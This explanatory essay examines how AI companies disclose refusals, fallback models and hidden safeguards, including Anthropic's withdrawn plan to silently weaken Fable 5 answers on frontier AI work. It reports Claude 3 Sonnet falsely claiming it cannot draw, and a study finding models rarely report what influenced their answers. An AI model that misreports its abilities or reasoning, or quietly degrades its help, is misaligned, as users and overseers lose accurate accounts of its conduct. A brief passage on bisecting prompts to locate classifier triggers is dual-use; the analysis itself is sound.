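Imagine an engineer who asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps stalling across hundreds of chips. A classifier recognises the subject, and one of these methods makes the model less helpful. The engineer gets a fluent answer that omits the most useful step. Checking the logs, as the Codex subscriber did, would probably not help, because Fable 5 really did write the answer. (In a later report, Fortune describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but the system card ruled that out.)

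Comparing notes with other engineers might not help either. If the safeguard responds to the subject of the request, everyone who asks about stalled training runs will get weak answers. They may all conclude that Fable 5 is bad at this kind of work, when the company actually chose to weaken its answers. An engineer working alone might instead spend the afternoon rewriting the question.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. How often those organisations would get weakened answers depends on their share of all traffic. If they sent 1% of it, about 3% of their requests would be affected, compared with about 30% if they sent only 0.1%.

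Anthropic gave two main reasons for the restriction. It wanted to limit how much recent models can speed up the development of their successors. Its terms of service also already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The reaction began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces it to this one paragraph in a 319-page document. Critics were therefore reacting mainly to what Anthropic said it would do, rather than to answers they could show it had weakened.

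Some critics objected to the secrecy. Willison did not want a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it supported those who say AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

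Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding back its rivals. Howard thought this would keep the frontier moving and worsen the imbalance of power. Howard proposed instead that the company with the leading model stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried that scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

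Anthropic reversed its policy of secrecy on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, from that week, flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model. Anthropic promised that users would see this "every time it happens". Developers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal.

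The change addressed Willison's objection but not Howard's, because the restriction remained. Anthropic now also defended the restriction on national security grounds. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and the company did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Even if the number had stayed the same, people would have noticed more of them because the fallback was now visible. Under the original design, a biologist whose harmless project resembled frontier AI work would have received a worse answer and perhaps blamed the question. Now the biologist knows that a classifier triggered the fallback and can complain about it.

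### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains three changes to the product that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. None of them switched users to another model or deliberately limited answers on any subject. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The company says it never intentionally makes its models worse.

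| What changed | Dates in 2026 | Effect on users | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent | Set the default back to high, or higher for its newest model |
| Software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | Corrected the bug |
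| A hidden instruction told the model to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Removed the instruction |

The second change was the hardest for users to detect. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. To save time and money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later step. A programmer who asked Claude Code to reorganise some files and returned over an hour later with a follow-up request would see it carry on working but seem to forget why it was doing what it did.

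The bug lasted only until the user closed the affected session. A programmer who gave up, wrote a more careful prompt and started a new session would have got a better result, and would naturally have credited the prompt. Starting a new session with the old prompt would also have avoided the bug.

Programmers could not easily find the cause by comparing experiences, either. For example, three colleagues using Claude Code on March 30 could each have had a different experience. Ana keeps the default settings and works without a break, so only the lower reasoning effort affects her. Ben also keeps the defaults but takes a long lunch, so both the lower effort and the bug affect him. Carla has set the effort back to high and takes no break, so neither affects her. If Ben asks whether Claude Code has got worse, Carla will say no and Ana will say it has got a little worse.

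The three differ most obviously in how they work and what they ask for, so Ben might well conclude that Carla writes better prompts. Two weeks later, on April 13, all three would find the tool working normally again, but on April 16 it would get worse for a new reason. Anthropic had the same difficulty finding the cause on a larger scale, because the combined effect of the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline with no single starting date.

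The problems reached users despite the company's tests, for different reasons. The tests did detect a slight loss of intelligence from the change in reasoning effort, but Anthropic accepted it in exchange for much faster answers. Very long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. Users' complaints later persuaded the company that it had made the wrong choice.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

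The instruction to be brief limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline. It ran a wider set of tests only after the complaints, removing lines from the hidden instructions to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop.

No individual user could have measured a drop that small in the four days the instruction was in place. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 80% of a programmer's tasks and the instruction lowers this to 77%. The programmer would need to run about 2,900 tasks with the instruction and another 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

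Anthropic disclosed the lower reasoning effort in a message in the program, which explained the new default and the reason for it. Users could choose a higher setting. After complaints, the company added notices at startup and a more prominent control, but most users kept the medium setting.

Some users who kept the default may have preferred faster answers. Others probably closed the announcement without reading it, or did not connect it with a bad answer three weeks later. Those who read it learned that the model would think less, but not which of their tasks would suffer. Anthropic could not infer that users were content with the default from how many kept it, and in the end it relied on what users told it.

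Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, and introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual release should help the company catch mistakes by comparing users who have a change with users who don't. But it makes comparison harder for users, because two colleagues may unknowingly have different versions on the same day.

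### Whom the users blamed

In public, users mostly blamed the companies. Some GPT-5 users suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them about the router. Public complaints are a biased sample, though, because users who still think their prompts may be at fault are more likely to rewrite them than to post about the problem.

Not everyone in these discussions assumed the company was responsible. In the forum thread about GPT-5.3-Codex, one user advised others to "be careful it's not you causing the issue". Codex had added a lot of ugly code to a set of tests, and this user had traced the problem to a stray record in their own database. The diagnosis seems correct, but the same advice would have misled a developer whose requests were going to GPT-5.2.

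Users in these cases were therefore at risk of blaming themselves, though nobody can tell from complaints how common this was. The risk is probably greatest for people who don't know that their assistant uses several models, have no record of earlier results and use it too rarely to notice a change. Most of the users who uncovered these changes, by contrast, used the products for hours a day, read system cards or knew where to find the logs. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the Claude Code problems because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

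An ordinary user can borrow part of their method by keeping an old prompt as a control. The manager, for instance, could save her question about the last day to cancel the Scottish contract, along with the correct answer and her test result of 15 successes in 20 runs. If her new requests start going badly, she can run the old one 20 more times in new chats. If only six succeeded, that would be strong evidence that something other than her recent wording had changed.

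The control would probably reveal a model switch that affected her whole account or a large change in the default settings, but it would miss a 3% decline. It would also miss a safeguard that responds only to certain subjects, because a question about cancelling a contract would not trigger it. And it would miss a bug like the one in Claude Code, because each new chat would start without it.

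## What assistants should tell users about refusals and redirects

The manager would have less need for a control prompt if the company told her whenever it changed its help. Companies already do this to some extent, but people disagree about how much legibility users should have, meaning how far they can tell that a company withheld or changed its help, which part of the product was responsible, and why.

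### Five steps of disclosure

Suppose the manager again asks the assistant when her firm can cancel its contract for laboratory chemicals. The contract's appendix on toxicity triggers a biology classifier, so a less capable model answers her. The AI company could tell her up to five things.

| What the company discloses | Example | Misattribution it could prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it withheld or changed its help | "A safety check affected this answer" | Blaming her wording for a weak answer | An interruption, and a signal that attackers can use |
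| Which model answered | "Opus 5 wrote this" | Blaming the model she selected for another model's mistakes | Little, beyond revealing how the company routes requests |
| The policy area | "Biology" | Thinking that the word "cancel" sounded threatening | A hint for attackers, and a possible insult to everyone else |
| What triggered the decision | "Something in the attached file" | Rewording her question when the appendix is the cause | More help for attackers, and extra work to identify the trigger |
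| How to appeal or get help elsewhere | A link to a complaint form | Deciding that nothing she does will make a difference | Staff time, and checks on applicants who may lie |

The first step, telling the manager that a safety check intervened, matters most because it gives her an explanation other than "I worded that badly", even if she learns nothing else.

Telling users which model answered is not enough, because a company can weaken an answer without changing the model. Anthropic originally planned to do this to some of Claude Fable 5's answers. A label reading "Fable 5 wrote this" would have been true, but users would have wrongly taken it to mean that nothing had happened to the answer.

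### Claude's notices and settings

When a classifier blocks a request in Claude's apps, the software by default runs the same request on a less capable model. Anthropic promises to notify users of the switch and label the response with the name of the model that answered. The menu stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, but the original request is still in the chat and may trigger the classifier again. The manager would probably do better to start a new chat without the appendix.

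Users can also turn off "Switch models when a message is flagged". If they do, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it unchanged to a less capable model. This suits people who would rather wait than get a weaker answer. Switching is on by default, so most people will probably never see the pause.

Developers who connect their own software to Claude can get more detail. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when the model produces no output.

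| Category | What Anthropic is trying to prevent | Charge if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Help with malware or attacks on software | No |
| Biology | Help with dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| Frontier language models | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Copying of the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| General harms | Other breaches of its usage policy | No |

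A refusal normally comes with a category and a short explanation, but some refusals fit no named category and come with neither. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger each named category, except that it makes no such statement about reasoning extraction.

The refusal category can show whether rewording is worthwhile. Anthropic generally advises developers to retry a refused request on a different model, because the same model will usually refuse again. But someone who asks Claude to write out its private reasoning word for word may trigger the reasoning-extraction classifier. For these requests, Anthropic doesn't recommend another model and advises changing the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation of the answer. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell which advice applies.

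Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it limits the charge to the three categories in which it measured few false positives. If a developer's program sent the chemicals contract with five differently worded prompts, the developer could pay for the model to read it five times and receive five refusals. An answer from a fallback model would cost extra, though Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching. People who pay for refusals have especially good reason to want to know when rewording won't help.

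Disclosure can also lapse partway through a conversation. If a developer uses Anthropic's automatic fallback and a model declines a message, later messages may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The responses to those later messages include the model's name but no marker of a switch, because no model declined the messages. A developer who displays a warning only when the marker appears would tell the user about the fallback for the first message but not for the later ones.

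Anthropic gives users less help with the last two steps. Its sample explanation for developers restates the category but doesn't identify the passage responsible. Anthropic invites reports of mistaken blocks, but these reports may help later users more than the person who complained. Life-science organisations and security professionals can apply for fuller access to some models, but a manager with a supply contract belongs to neither group.

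### OpenAI's notices

OpenAI's practice differs between products. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API that developers use to access OpenAI's models. An extra check may delay an answer, and the product then either continues the answer or withholds it. OpenAI says the notice about the check does not by itself mean that the user has broken its rules.

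Users can give a withheld answer a thumbs-down. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request, users can contact support, ideally with the exact safety message, the model, the time and time zone, a request ID and a description of the task with private details removed. A professional developer may have all this information, but many ordinary users won't know where to find a request ID.

Vaughan reports that Codex users see a notice when OpenAI reroutes a request, and that people doing security work can apply for fuller access through OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use its specialised cybersecurity models through the API can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. Their requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the developer has given each user a separate identifier,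 OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation.

A small firm might sell a security assistant to 200 customers without setting up identifiers. If one customer's activity crosses the threshold, the assistant stops working for all 200. OpenAI discloses the reason to the firm, but if the firm's software translates the error code into "Something went wrong, please try again", the other 199 customers may start rewording their requests.

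ChatGPT has relied partly on users asking which model they are using to disclose that it has switched models. The Decoder reported that its 2025 safety routing became apparent only when users asked about the model, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* repeated that October that ChatGPT would name the active model on request. Usage limits can also cause a switch. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a smaller model as the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A user who learned only the smaller model's name would not know whether a safeguard or a usage limit had caused the switch.

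Labels can also be wrong. In August 2026, users in an OpenAI forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, complained that a small model was answering although they had selected GPT-5.6 Sol. One reported that the details beside the message still named Sol. That user seems to have inferred the switch from poor answers, which are weak evidence. A reply in the thread said a team was investigating. If the user was right, the label was worse than no label, because it gave people a reason to rule out the true cause.

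A company cannot tell users about a change it has not noticed. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4 and explained the mistake in its release notes. For those 25 days, users who had chosen Extended for its longer thinking time got less of it than before. The later explanation could at least help them reconsider what they had concluded about their prompts.

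### What users gain from disclosure

A user who knows a request was blocked can stop rewording it and look for help elsewhere. The chemist studying snake venom could try a different model, consult a colleague or apply to an access programme. Without a notice, the chemist might spend an afternoon rewording a question that was already clear.

Users also need to know which model answered so they can decide how carefully to check its answer. Suppose the model the manager selected answers about 90% of her contract questions correctly and the fallback model about 70%. If she doesn't know about the switch, she will check the answer as lightly as usual, although an error is three times as likely. She may also blame the selected model for the fallback's mistakes and cancel a subscription that serves her well on most subjects.

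People who pay for a particular model can also fairly expect either to get it or to find out that they didn't. A company can reserve the right to switch models in its terms, but customers can't tell from a general warning which answers came from the cheaper or weaker model.

Experiments on refusals, including work by Nahar and colleagues, measured users' satisfaction rather than whether they blamed themselves. The argument for disclosure therefore depends mostly on what users could do with the information, which some could use to cause harm.

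### Help for attackers

Suppose an attacker has written a prompt of 64 sentences, one of which triggers a classifier. If the company highlights the sentence, the attacker finds it immediately. If the company reveals only that it blocked the request, the attacker can test half of the sentences, see whether that half contains the trigger, and keep halving. Six tests are enough. (Finding the trigger may take longer in practice, since a classifier can react to a combination of sentences.)

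If the company instead weakens the answer silently, the attacker may never realise there is a trigger to find, because someone who asks for a dangerous recipe may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one without trying it. Hiding the whole intervention could mislead an attacker for much longer than hiding only the trigger, which in this example delays them by only a few tests. So this objection applies to the first step of disclosure as well as the later ones.

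It still doesn't justify hiding interventions in general. Even in its original plan for Fable 5, Anthropic blocked biology and cybersecurity requests visibly, although it fears catastrophic misuse in those areas. If a visible block is acceptable when the danger is a biological weapon, it is hard to see why chip design needs a hidden one. The engineers Anthropic wanted to hold back could also measure whether Fable 5's advice sped up a training run, so they could notice poor advice more easily than most people.

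Secrecy misleads harmless users as well. In the earlier hypothetical example of a wide safety margin, the classifier caught 99 dangerous requests and 20,000 harmless ones. If the company had silently weakened all those answers, it would have misled about 200 harmless users for every dangerous one. It can hinder attackers who keep trying variations in other ways, for example by restricting their accounts or charging for blocked requests.

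An AI company might have a better reason for secrecy when it has strong evidence against a particular person. Many countries similarly forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported for suspected money laundering, because a warning could ruin the investigation. A classifier that mostly stops harmless people does not provide strong evidence against any one of them.

A company could disclose where the trigger was without revealing the exact words. A notice that pointed to "something in the attached file" would stop the manager from rewriting her question. She could then find the responsible page of a 64-page contract in about six tests by removing half of the remaining pages each time, just as the attacker found the sentence. An attacker who had put dangerous text in the file would learn very little from the notice.

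### Accusations and ignored notices

Some notices make harmless work sound suspicious. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that security engineers doing routine defensive work have seen a banner about "multiple flags" on their conversations. They might be checking how a program stores passwords, or whether a known flaw affects software they depend on. The phrase could suggest that OpenAI is keeping a record of their misconduct.

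Different wording would solve much of this. OpenAI's reassurance that an extra check is not a finding of wrongdoing would help users more in the notice than on a help page. A company with a wide safety margin could also say that the check stops many harmless requests, which is true and spares the user's feelings.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, recognises the same danger in refusals that a model writes. In one example, a user wants content that makes a competitor look bad. OpenAI disapproves of a reply that refuses to spread false information, because the user had not asked for anything false. The better reply offers to highlight the strengths of the user's own product.

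A notice risks insulting users mainly when it names the policy area. "Opus 5 wrote this answer" doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong. Saying nothing can also hurt innocent users, because they may conclude that they can't write a decent prompt.

People may also stop reading notices if they see too many. How quickly this happens will depend on what they work on. If the messages affected by Anthropic's frontier AI safeguard (about 0.03% of traffic) were spread evenly across users, someone who sent 20 messages a day would see a notice about twice a year. But the affected messages come mostly from a few organisations, so an engineer at one of them might see several notices in a morning.

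A label beside the answer is less intrusive than a pop-up. The engineer can ignore it while the work is going well and check it when an answer seems odd. The risk of fatigue therefore justifies interrupting people rarely, but not withholding the information. Anthropic's combination of a notice at the switch and a label on the response seems sensible.

### Models that explain themselves

A false explanation can be worse than none, because it leads the user to try the wrong remedy. How reliable an explanation is depends heavily on whether it comes from the model or from the software that made the decision.

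Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes older Claude models that denied abilities they had. When asked whether it was "physically" able to draw a cat using text characters, Claude 3 Sonnet said yes, but when asked about a bomb, it claimed it could not draw at all. This split occurred in about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects Anthropic tested, and the reverse never occurred. Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the behaviour and did not estimate how common it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do this with drawings.

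A user who believed Claude 3 Sonnet's explanation would have looked for a product that could draw, when asking for a different subject would have worked. The user could not have known from a single conversation that the explanation was false.

The October 2026 study *Did the Model Use That?* planted answer keys in hidden instructions and also included a larger test of users' suggestions. In that test, researchers gave eleven frontier models trivia questions and common misconceptions, along with a user's suggested answer. The models had to finish by naming any information they had relied on.

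To test whether a suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed it and asked the same question four more times. Suppose the user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. The suggestion counts as influential if the model answers "Sydney" at most once in the four runs without it, and as not influential if the model answers "Sydney" at least three times. The researchers left out cases where the model answered "Sydney" twice.

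Nine of the models credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31% of the time. The other two credited them more often, but also credited suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the others, so its statements were almost useless for telling the two apart. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. No frontier model scored above 0.66 on a measure that averages accuracy over the two kinds of case, where guessing scores 0.50.

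Training can improve these statements. The researchers took answers from four small open models, corrected only the final line about what the model had relied on, and trained the models on the corrected answers. The models' scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, which users don't see, had no such benefit. That model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer.

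The improvement barely extended to answers suggested in the system prompt, for which one of the trained models went from 0.62 to 0.63. This is unfortunate for users, who can see their own suggestions but not the company's instructions. The training included no system-prompt notes, so different training might do better.

The experiment covered what influenced short factual answers. It did not test why a model refused, which model was running, or whether users act on such statements. But if a model often can't report the effect of a suggestion it can see, users should not rely on its account of a decision made elsewhere in the product. For example, a classifier can block a request before the model writes anything. If the manager asks Opus 5 why Fable 5 did not answer her, Opus 5 can only guess unless the software has given it the reason.

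The software that blocked or rerouted the request can record what it did. A notice based on that record can still mislead users, as the "cyber" label on harmless story prompts did. An accurate notice would have said that a cybersecurity check stopped the request, without claiming that the request could enable a cyberattack.

The possibility of false reasons is therefore a weak argument against the first two steps. The company's software can record that a classifier acted and which model ran, although the August complaints show that someone has to test the labels. The argument is stronger against naming a trigger, because there may be no single passage that triggered a classifier that scores the whole conversation. In that case, the notice should state that the trigger is unknown.

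### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. If Claude helps with a task, Anthropic wants it to do its best or make clear where it is falling short, and not to present deliberately poor work as its best. Claude can use its judgment about whether to give its reasons for holding back.

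OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model that can't fully answer for safety reasons should usually explain why briefly, then help as far as it safely can. If a user openly states an illegal purpose, a plain refusal is enough. The *Model Spec* also says refusals should not preach or comment on the assistant itself.

The wording that OpenAI's guidance recommends for refusals can be ambiguous. If a user requests a graphic sex scene, OpenAI approves of the reply "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content", followed by an offer of a milder version. It disapproves of "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because the tone may seem judgmental. The first reply is kinder and more specific, but "can't" makes a rule sound like an inability. "I'm not allowed to write explicit sexual content" would be just as polite and would make the cause clear. OpenAI revised the guidance in August 2026 and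 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

These documents mainly describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". A model can follow such a framework perfectly while other software weakens its answers. For its own consumer products, OpenAI also commits in the *Model Spec* to being open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it.

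Anthropic wanted Claude to be open about holding back, yet planned a safeguard that would have made Fable 5 hold back secretly. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this gap undermines promises of openness. The techniques behind such a safeguard could also make an honest model less honest about sensitive questions, or an impartial one favour a particular government. A company could apply them to one political party or even one person, and this would be very hard for outsiders to detect. Governments might also pressure companies to use them, as they have pressured social media companies over what people can post.

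Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. It also wants them to apply their published standards to the whole deployed system, or to write a "system spec" alongside the model spec. Employees could then reasonably blow the whistle on a hidden intervention, as they could on a breach of the model spec. Forethought admits voluntary pledges give fairly weak protection and hopes outside verification will follow.

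A pledge against undisclosed interventions would need careful wording. Anthropic had disclosed its plan for Fable 5, but only in a single paragraph of the system card. Forethought anticipates this problem by asking for prominent disclosure. But the manager still couldn't tell from a prominent policy whether it had affected today's answer, so the pledge would also have to require a notice on each affected response.

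The pledge also would not prevent accidents such as OpenAI's change to the Extended setting. A system spec could help more, because it would give the company a published standard to test its product against.

In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but accepts that clear rules make sense when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. That reasoning supports a firm rule of disclosure, because a government that wants answers secretly altered has less room to apply pressure if the company has publicly ruled this out. Companies may still need some flexibility, since a rigid rule might someday protect an attacker, but they could write in a narrow exception for investigations of serious misuse.

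### The duty to give reasons in European law

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their material, restricts their payments, or suspends their account because it considers the material illegal or contrary to its terms.

The company's statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, and the law or contract term at issue. It must also disclose whether the company used automated tools and explain how the user can challenge the decision. These requirements closely match every step in the table except naming the model, which has no equivalent for a removed post.

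The law applies to hidden restrictions as well as obvious ones. Its introductory text mentions "shadow banning", in which a platform limits who can see a person's posts without telling them. This is the closest social media equivalent to an assistant silently weakening an answer. Lawmakers also took into account that some people abuse explanations. Companies only have to give reasons as specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and they don't have to give any for deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, such as spam.

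The manager probably could not use Article 17 to demand an explanation of her blocked request. The article covers hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. An assistant stores chats and files, so parts of it may qualify, but it is unsettled how far the definition covers such products. Even if it does cover them, the article concerns restrictions on material that the user supplied. The company declined to have one of its models write something new about the manager's contract, but it did not remove or hide the contract itself.

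Her case would be stronger if the company suspended her account over the appendix or took down a chat she had shared publicly. To cover refusals and silent redirects, lawmakers would have to extend the duty to answers that a company withholds or weakens, and require the company to name the model.
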